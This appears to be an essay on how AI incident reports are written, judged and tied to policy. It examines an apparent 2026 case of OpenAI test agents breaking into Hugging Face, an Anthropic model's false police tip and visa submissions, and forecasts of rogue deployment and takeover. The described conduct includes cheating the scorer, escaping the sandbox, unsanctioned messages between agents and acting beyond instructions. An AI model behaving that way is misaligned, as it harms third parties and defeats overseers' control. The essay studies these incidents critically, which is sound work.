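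The agencies' full name for the category, "SI control incident", is less helpful. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under this rule, a calendar assistant booking the wrong room could count as a super intelligence control incident. A writer who wants to inform people should write "control incident" and explain it.

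NIST had proposed two plainer categories in slides for a May 2026 workshop: attacks on AI systems, and harm that AI systems do through misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute may divide its main incident guidance in a similar way. Workshop participants wanted common formats for documenting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

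Readers focus on different people depending on the category. They look for an attacker and question the victim's defences when a story is about a cybersecurity incident, but ask what the operator allowed its agents to do when it is about a control incident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was first reported as a cybersecurity incident and, within a week, as a control incident. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), which appeared before the source was public, described a coming contest between defenders' and adversaries' AI tools. That picture turned out to be wrong once the source was known, even though Hugging Face's logs of the attack were the same. If a criminal had ordered the agents to attack, the same logs would be evidence of a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident.

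An executive at the security company Mitiga raised a different objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent, the activities the guidance mainly covers. The objection is fair for reporting, because effects on others can become an afterthought in a form designed for the operator. The article also shows that a first account can persist after it has been revised. It repeats that Anthropic "mainly blamed harness and operational failures" for its own test incidents, although Anthropic had replaced that explanation in September with one of biased reasoning and recklessness.

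### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July to August 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data and did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

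This was a good first account, and Hugging Face stated plainly what it did not know. The weakest part was a section on what the event meant, where the company wrote that AI-driven "offensive tooling is no longer theoretical". That wording implies that somebody wanted to attack. Hugging Face also advised defenders to keep a capable model they can run on their own machines, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack data. The advice followed from its experience, but it also suited a company that hosts such models. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

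OpenAI (2026) published its own account, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", on 21 July. In the second sentence, it attributed the attack to several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it called "pre-release". OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer, and had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

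OpenAI added dated updates above the original text on 28 and 29 July. It wrote that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. The dates and the unaltered original text let readers compare the versions. But in the first update, OpenAI presented the change about the model as a clarification. It should have called the change a correction, because most people would take "pre-release" to mean that a release was planned.

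The full OpenAI technical report followed on 26 August, with a companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI's updates, 28 and 29 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Hugging Face's monitoring | Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and OpenAI's security team found it "internally" | No change | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected a later alert to it on 20 July |
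| The agents' aim | Not given | To steal answers to the test | No change | To cheat on the test, though most agents already had the answer and were trying to satisfy the scoring software |
| Earlier warning signs | None given | None given | None given | Several in May, June and July |
| Cause | Flaws in its data processing, and an unknown attacker's AI agents | Capable models with reduced safeguards, and a previously unknown software flaw | More detail on the flaw | Cheating that training had rewarded, tasks with no known solution, unauthorised messages between agents, missing safeguards and slow escalation |

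OpenAI's July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" was true but misleading about the sequence of events. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. OpenAI concluded that it was probably looking at the same attackers only on 20 July, when the two companies compared the credentials they had each found. Including these dates would have made clear that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

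Earlier warning signs were the largest omission from the July account. The August documents contain this sequence:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to reach the internet without permission and failed.
- From 12 May, agents left notes for one another in a shared software store, which became an improvised message board.
- By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access.
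- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. A second alert led OpenAI to take the store offline and repair it.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI listed these events under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident", which leaves the July attack as the only incident. Under the federal definitions, which came out seven weeks later, the internet access in May could count as a separate control incident. The same timeline could have appeared under the title "Three months of control incidents at OpenAI". OpenAI's scope is reasonable for a report about Hugging Face, but the report is not a count of how often OpenAI's agents broke out.

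The two August documents differ on how much these signals should have mattered. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which admits a fault rather than just a possibility, and added that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quoted the milder version, so many Fortune readers will have seen only that one.

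The account of the agents' aim also changed. In July, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. The research organisations METR and Redwood examined agent transcripts, mainly from 7 to 13 July, under terms agreed with OpenAI. They told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answer to any task when they attacked, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's companion post gives largely the same account. Some agents had read online that the scorer also checked *how* a model had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

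"They stole the answers" and "they tried to deceive the scorer" describe problems that need different fixes. Securing the answers better might prevent theft but would do little to stop attempts at deception. OpenAI had to say something about motive in July because people wanted to know why its models had attacked another company. It could have written that the agents' reasoning referred repeatedly to the test and that it had not yet established what they wanted from Hugging Face.

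OpenAI's August account explains the causes much more fully, but parts of it lean towards reassurance. The technical report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Although the combination may have been rare, the individual elements were not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so about one task in five could have produced the kind of frustration that led to trouble, and agents had been using message boards since May. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing had increased during the training of the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

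OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved its monitoring tools using what it learned from this incident, at least for the retrospective review. If the deployed system had the same improvements, the result shows that OpenAI can now recognise this attack, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would recognise a different one. The claim that customers' safeguards "can" cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold comes from preliminary experiments and is worded as a best case.

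Forlini also noted that OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that its technical report contained no code, unlike the post-mortem Hugging Face released in late July. Omitting code is easy to defend in a document about breaking into computers. The prompt matters more because readers need it to judge how far the agents departed from their instructions.

### Played down or played up

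OpenAI's July post drew two opposite complaints. The first was that the company had played the event down. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was not finished. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had praised the collaboration in a quotation at the end of the post. Four days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

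The title is the best evidence for this complaint. The companies were working together by 21 July, but a reader who saw only the title would learn that there was a partnership and an incident, not who had attacked whom. An unsigned summary on the website NeuronFeed badly misread it, stating that the incident happened while the two companies were doing "joint evaluation work" and that both had contained it before it did significant damage. A plainer title, such as "OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test", would have been much harder to misread without being longer. Axios published a similarly plain title on the same day, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although OpenAI had named a combination of models.

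The second complaint was that OpenAI had played up the event. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that the post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". This complaint also has some merit, because the post promoted OpenAI's models as well as admitting fault. It called the incident "unprecedented" and referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It also included a chart of how well recent models perform in cyber tests and invited defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's own models.

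The complaints are compatible because they concern different facts. OpenAI emphasized what its models could do and gave less prominence to what its staff had missed, and both choices suit a company that sells capable models. The evidence has mostly supported its claims about the models. In August, OpenAI reported that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and Hugging Face's logs showed a large intrusion from the start. OpenAI's account of what its staff missed has held up less well. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same test, so somebody at OpenAI knew about it when the company published its post in July. Whoever wrote the post may not have known, since it appeared one day after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

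OpenAI wrote in July that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders and to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of", which would justify some of the emphasis on ability. It said it had switched off safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. In August it addressed the early warnings, saying that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of the message board and that it was still reviewing why. By then it was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. These explanations are plausible, but none of them made the July title necessary.

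People who write about an incident can have interests of their own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. Its author disclosed at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's post quoted Delangue without a similar disclosure, though his company had just received access to a restricted OpenAI programme and would soon ask for more.

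### Four dates

An incident has at least four dates: when it happened, when the operator noticed it, when the operator told the people affected, and when it told the public. The question "When did the company report it?" can therefore have several correct answers. Two cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show why an account should include all these dates.

In the first case, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. As Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about a real murder. The police later found the tip in their records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

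| Date | What happened | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model sent the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to detect the incident, and it needs better monitoring of its automated tests to shorten that time. It then knew about the tip for nine days before telling the department, so that part of the delay was its choice. Nine days may be reasonable if the company was still working out what had happened, but a report that gives only the total delay hides the nine days that Anthropic needs to justify.

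Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. The TechRadar article lists 72 days for Anthropic's false tip, 84 days for an OpenAI breach in Australia and about four months for a Google one. But the first figure runs from the event to its detection, the second from the breach to notice, and the third until Google confirmed what had happened. Anthropic gave notice after 81 days, almost the same delay as OpenAI's.

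The second case involved the 20 visa applications on the State Department's live site. Anderson writes that a model submitted forms when it should have stopped before submission, but she doesn't name the site. She dates the false tip but not the forms, so her readers can work out the delay in only one of the two cases. Anthropic said that it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The date of notice is especially important for forms like these, because officials may spend time processing an application until they know it came from a machine.

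The instructions also differed. For the visa forms, the model crossed an explicit limit. For the false tip, Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, but had not expressly ruled out sending forms. "Claude ignored its instructions" would therefore be a fair summary of the visa case but a doubtful one of the false tip. The false tip could still be a control incident under the federal definition, which includes implicit rules, if one spam message counts as significant. Anthropic separated actual from potential severity, as a good account should, by writing that the cases had limited impact but that the same behaviour could do much more harm as models become more powerful.

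### What a second account adds

In most incidents, the operator knows what the agent was told and what it wrote, and the affected organisation knows what reached its systems and what was there to find, so a complete account needs both. In November 2026, Trajectory Labs, as the operator, and Epoch AI, as the affected organisation, gave accounts of agents probing Epoch's website for answers that did not exist.

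Epoch was best placed to establish that there were no answers to find. The agents' transcripts could show that they were looking for answers, but a reader with only the transcripts might conclude that the agents had nearly stolen something. A reader with only the website's logs would see a series of odd requests and could not tell whether they came from a test, a criminal or a badly written program. With both, a reader can separate what the agents attempted from what they could have achieved, and rate the attempt and the potential harm differently.

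Two accounts also make it harder for either side to slant the story, because the tester and the website's owner have different interests. The tester wants its test to look well contained, and the owner wants its site to look secure. If both report something that embarrasses one of them, it is probably true. Their agreement is less convincing if they compared drafts before publishing, so each should state what it had seen of the other's evidence.

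The logs can also help estimate how many unauthorised logins both sides missed. Suppose the room-booking agent has been working for customers for a month. The company's log shows 12 unauthorised logins and the calendar provider's log shows 10, of which 8 appear in both. The company therefore caught 8 of the provider's 10, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all the logins, the total is 15 (12 ÷ 0.8). The two logs together contain 14 different logins (12 + 10 − 8), so there is probably about one that is in neither. This works only if the logs fail independently. If both stop recording during the same nightly update, the real number could be much higher.

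Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to tell that they were investigating the same incident because their records matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On a smaller scale, the Philadelphia police looked up the false tip in their own records instead of relying on Anthropic's description. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach suggests separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed, which is a useful way to read any pair of accounts.

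### The 2025 espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign two months earlier. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

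Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include technical traces, such as the internet addresses and malicious files the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's public report included no such traces and did not name the victims, so outsiders could not test the attribution to China or look for targets beyond the thirty reported.

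Another problem with the 80 to 90% figure is that its meaning depends on the unit of work. If an AI makes thousands of small requests and a person spends an afternoon choosing the target, the AI has done nearly all of the work by number of actions but perhaps much less by importance. Even with Anthropic's logs, two analysts could reach different percentages unless they first agreed on what to count.

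Some of the report went against Anthropic's interest in promoting a powerful model. It disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. The day after publication, the company also issued a dated correction to its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original speed would have made the attack sound far beyond anything people could do, and readers had no logs they could use to find the mistake themselves.

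Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the traces. Publishing them can expose victims and reveal to attackers what investigators have found, and Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But it could have given the evidence to an outside security firm and published that firm's view of the attribution and the 80 to 90% estimate. Without that, the public had only Anthropic's account of the espionage case. By contrast, Hugging Face had its own logs and had published first, so readers could compare OpenAI's account of July 2026 with Hugging Face's from the beginning.

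## Where policy positions belong

Organisations that report on a test or an incident often want to recommend what governments or companies should do about it. They can keep these recommendations separate from the facts in five main ways.

| Option | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make no recommendations | People with opposing policies can cite the same document | The choice of topics can still favour one policy |
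| Put them in a labelled section | Readers can reject the recommendations and keep the rest | The same people write both parts and may fit the facts to the advice |
| Put them in a separate document | The factual report never mentions the policy | One organisation still chooses the facts and the timing |
| Let individuals publish them under their own names | The institution takes no position | Readers may credit the institution with the view anyway |
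| Leave them to another institution | The investigators have no policy to defend | It takes longer, and the other institution may do nothing |

### Accident investigators

Aviation uses the labelled section. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13, a set of standards it first adopted in 1951. The final report has four parts:

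- The *factual information* covers the flight, crew, aircraft, weather, recorders and wreckage.
- In the *analysis*, investigators reason about that information and may not bring in anything new.
- The *conclusions* list the findings and the causes or contributing factors.
- The *safety recommendations* propose ways to prevent another accident.

The limit on the analysis protects readers most. An investigator who thinks the pilot was tired must first put the duty roster in the factual part, where an airline that disagrees can use it too. Under the same rule, the company with the room-booking agent would have to publish the agent's notes before arguing that the agent had confused two calendars.

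The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Authorities that want to punish someone must hold separate proceedings. Other countries involved, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, have 60 days to comment on the draft report. The investigators must then change the text or, if the country prefers, attach its comments. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it is doing or why it will do nothing.

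US aviation also gives investigation and rulemaking to separate institutions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make rules for airlines. Congress barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though litigants can use the factual reports of its individual investigators. This lets the board argue about the causes of an accident without deciding who pays damages.

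The rule against blame works imperfectly because the NTSB has to name a "probable cause", and when that cause is a pilot's mistake, most people will read it as blame. Australia's investigators list contributing factors instead. Careful wording also can't settle every dispute. In its 2002 report on the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control movements but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's authorities still rejected the finding and blamed a mechanical fault. In July 2026, Anthropic failed to separate action from motive as the NTSB had. A 1999 study by the research organisation RAND criticised another part of the American system, in which manufacturers and airlines supply experts to investigations of crashes over which they may later be sued.

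Even a sound investigation can lead to a doubtful recommendation. After a 1989 crash in Sioux City, Iowa, killed a small child who had no seat of his own, the NTSB recommended that all infants on aircraft have their own restraints. The FAA declined to require this, because some families would drive instead of paying for another ticket, and driving is more dangerous. In 2003, the paediatrician Thomas Newman and colleagues estimated that such a rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States, but would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5 to 10% of the families switched to driving. Even a complete account of the crash could lack the facts about roads and ticket prices that the decision required.

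### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It does this mainly with conditional statements. For example, its 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* states that in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. People who think such a cut is too expensive and people who want to make it law can both accept this statement.

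Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, with authors present to keep the summaries consistent with the full reports. In 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on reducing emissions removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. David Victor, a political scientist who helped write the full report, objected publicly. Even if every remaining sentence was true, readers of the summary learned less about which countries' emissions were growing.

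Neutral wording can also hide a choice. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the IPCC, have argued that scenarios relying on the removal of large amounts of carbon dioxide later this century helped make that risky approach look realistic. In a 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, noted that the panel's leaders had been criticized for public statements that seemed to advocate particular policies, and warned that this could damage the panel's credibility. Other critics think the panel is too restrained. In 2021, Bruce Glavovic, an IPCC author, and two colleagues called for a halt to further assessments until governments acted on the existing ones.

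The International AI Safety Report has a similar mandate but gives governments less control. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks and how to manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies advise on the drafts, but the writers decide the content.

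This avoids deletions by diplomats, but not disputes over tone and scope. Ireland's representative on the panel for the 2024 interim edition dissented, objecting that the language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anybody did. The report concentrates on risks, so readers need other sources to weigh them against the benefits. The chairman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has strong public views, as the IPCC's leaders do. In 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His signature gives opponents of a pause an easy reason to distrust the report, though it doesn't show that the report is slanted.

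### An investigator's own view

In August 2026, METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, then published an essay on her own Substack, noting that the opinions were hers and not those of her employer or the other investigators. She wrote that the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quoted. She also expected that within six months, advanced agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running secretly inside an AI company.

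The separation was useful because the investigators' counts of agents and messages can be right even if Cotra's forecast is wrong, and people who find talk of a takeover absurd can still use the counts. Her 50% is a judgement of severity without a scale, so someone who agreed with her on every fact might have said 5%. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a 50% chance of a takeover. After readers asked questions, she added an explanation of how a rogue deployment might lead to a takeover, which gave critics specific steps to dispute.

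Platformer's columnist then wrote that AI capabilities had clearly outrun people's ability to understand and control them, and suggested listening to the industry's calls for a slowdown. He again disclosed his tie to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a July letter asking the US government to plan for a slowdown. The findings, the judgement of their severity and the policy suggestion came from different people in different documents, so a reader could accept one and reject the next.

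Readers did not always distinguish Cotra's views from METR's. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* wrote that "we have METR saying that this might be the last warning shot", but Cotra had written that in her own essay. Her disclaimer could not fully prevent this confusion, since people cared about her opinion largely because she had worked on the investigation. METR could reduce the problem by stating in its reports that it takes no position on policy and that its staff may publish their own positions elsewhere.

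### Policy in company documents

Anthropic stated its support for pacing (deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models) twice in its September assessment of its own security incidents, in the introduction and in the summary of findings. Both times it wrote "we support", so readers can recognise the sentence as a policy position.

The reasoning is harder to evaluate. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use, and called this "one reason we support pacing frontier AI development". The same finding would support spending more on such tests, or keeping models away from sensitive work until the tests improve. Anthropic also believed that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated from the internet as intended, which supports a much cheaper remedy for this problem. It didn't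 compare these options. The assessment didn't need its two sentences on pacing, because deleting them would leave every finding unchanged.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate policy documents in June, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on state laws and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests AI models. Anthropic (2026) made its own proposals for a federal law. These documents help readers judge later claims that an incident made a policy necessary, because they show what each company already wanted.

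On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gave the company's reasons: the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. He named no incident, but Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the company was acting "after some of its own AI agents went rogue". Many readers will infer that the agents' behavior prompted the request.

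The incident may well have influenced OpenAI. Lehane proposed requiring companies to notify an organisation if their models, during development or testing, get around its security and into its protected systems. This closely describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Lehane's post doesn't mention that OpenAI had recently been in that position, though the incident is probably the best evidence that such a rule is needed. Advocacy should still include the relevant facts, even when it is published separately from the factual disclosure.

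In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were moving too slowly to keep up with AI. According to The Decoder, he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, and cited his company's experience with Claude Mythos Preview. By 12 September, he had gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises the two reasons he gave: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei named openly, had happened.

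The incident supports some steps of Amodei's argument better than others. METR's investigation supports the claim that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack. Amodei's description of them as a "fanatically devoted collective" is an interpretation. He then made a forecast, quoted at length in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

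Whether Amodei's forecast could come true depends on how fast models improve, how many computers remain vulnerable and how quickly defenders respond. One attack provides little evidence about any of these. He presented the forecast as a worry, with a range of dates, but Franzen's opening paragraph gave only "within half a year", the early end of the range.

Another of Amodei's proposals is much more closely connected to the published record. He wanted outside evaluators to have permanent, employee-level access to AI companies, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. His reason, as Ball quoted it, was that however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Readers can check past reports for this problem, and can support outside evaluators because of it without believing his forecast or wanting a slowdown.

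### A campaign group that grades companies

Campaign groups face the same problem. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter that Bengio signed. It also publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, using evidence the institute supplies.

People who don't share the institute's aims can still use its 2025 evidence on incident reporting fairly easily. It wrote "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It was reporting the result of a search and didn't claim that the companies had no such framework. The institute also listed eight OpenAI reports on malicious use and printed the company's description of its emergency plans, so a defender of OpenAI could quote the same page.

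The institute's priorities still affect the comparison. It compared the evidence with a voluntary EU code under which companies report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Someone who thinks the code is too strict may see little wrong with a company that doesn't follow it. For the Chinese companies, the institute described national laws on unlawful content and acknowledged that these were not directly about catastrophic risks. Readers comparing the two groups need to notice that the entries mostly describe voluntary practices for the American companies and legal duties for the Chinese ones.

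### The dispute over motive

Much of the argument about these warnings was about the companies' motives. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* collected accusations from several sides. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to impress investors before their share offerings and were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on science and technology, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

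China's *Global Times* made nearly the opposite accusation, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan can hardly have been designed both to help China and to hold it back, and neither accusation shows whether AI agents are dangerous.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. Her objection can hold even if the warnings are true, because it concerns how much attention they get. But the line between present and future harm is less clear for the Hugging Face attack, because it had real victims and is also one of Amodei's reasons for fearing something worse.

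Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads an AI safety advocacy group, feared that the companies' talk would use up the political will for stronger measures. Many on the American left had also suspected that talk of AI risk was company marketing, though Jasmine Sun, a writer who took part in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, thought this had changed by September 2026.

Other critics point to what the companies do. In June, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who said that if the leading company wanted to slow AI down, it could stop using its best model for its own AI research while letting others use it. Howard, who opposed a slowdown himself, accused Anthropic of doing the reverse. He was questioning whether Anthropic means what it says, but the company's advice could still be correct even if it doesn't follow it.

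The companies answered mostly by defending their motives. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about risks and advocating regulation even when it was accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they govern. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. A long record of asking for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company hoping to burden its rivals could do the same. Pausing training is costly, so it is better evidence, though OpenAI also had a practical reason to pause because its agents had repeatedly got past its controls.

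### Testing the accusation against the proposals

Readers can check part of the accusation about a moat without guessing anyone's intentions. AI Central, a newsletter, argued that large companies can easily afford audits and embedded evaluators, while developers who release their models for anyone to run may have no central organisation to embed an evaluator in. This concern about the cost of the rules is reasonable, but Lehane proposed applying them only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and exempting start-ups and small developers. Anthropic's June proposals also stated that compliance with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law, which a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to propose.

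Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it, and preferred to choose their own evaluators. This is a doubtful description of OpenAI's overall position, because its June blueprint asked for a stronger CAISI. It is a fairer criticism of the September promises, which committed the companies to outside evaluators without settling who would choose them or how independent they would be. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation organisation, so he also has an interest in the terms of outside evaluation.

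AI Central's best argument is that the September proposals, which mostly concerned audits, reporting and evaluators, don't match the engineering failures behind the Hugging Face attack. Its claim that none of the proposals dealt with the engineering went too far, because OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements, and an evaluator with an employee's access could inspect a test environment. The useful part of the criticism, which doesn't require proving a bad motive, is that supporters of a rule need another reason for it if it would not have prevented the incident they cite.

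### What a motive can and can't show

The odds calculation from the ten-test example can also account for motives. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a company announces that it is real. If the company has nothing to gain, it might make this announcement 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds by 9, raising the reader's estimate to 69%.

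Now suppose the company profits from alarm and would make the announcement 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The announcement then raises the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.5, and the estimate from 20% to 27%. A strong enough motive can make the announcement almost worthless as evidence, but it can't push the estimate below 20%, because a company's reason to exaggerate a danger is not evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

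The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the risks. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there had been too much alarm, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers need. AI has been a major driver of recent American economic growth, which gives Trump a reason to play down its risks. These interests are good reasons not to rely on either man's word, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

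Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word is no weaker when someone benefits from it. Hugging Face's own logs show that a break-in happened, whatever OpenAI stood to gain from the news, but they don't show that AI threatens humanity. People who call the larger risk a hoax and people who believe in it should both give reasons for their view of whether more capable agents will do worse.

Motives matter more when a company controls the evidence, because its interests help readers guess which results are missing.

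### Whether finding a danger creates a duty to advise

Some people might object to keeping recommendations separate at all, arguing that whoever discovers a danger usually understands it best and has a duty to say what should happen next. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should say what to do about it as well as report its length. Cotra had read transcripts that hardly anyone else could see, and it would be strange if everyone except the investigators could discuss what the transcripts meant.

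The argument for including a recommendation in a report is strongest when the remedy follows directly from the finding and delay is dangerous. An engineer who finds a serious crack in a bridge should tell the owner to close it. Similarly, a developer that finds an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test should immediately tell other developers to check theirs. But finding the crack doesn't make the engineer an expert on how much a city should spend on bridges rather than hospitals.

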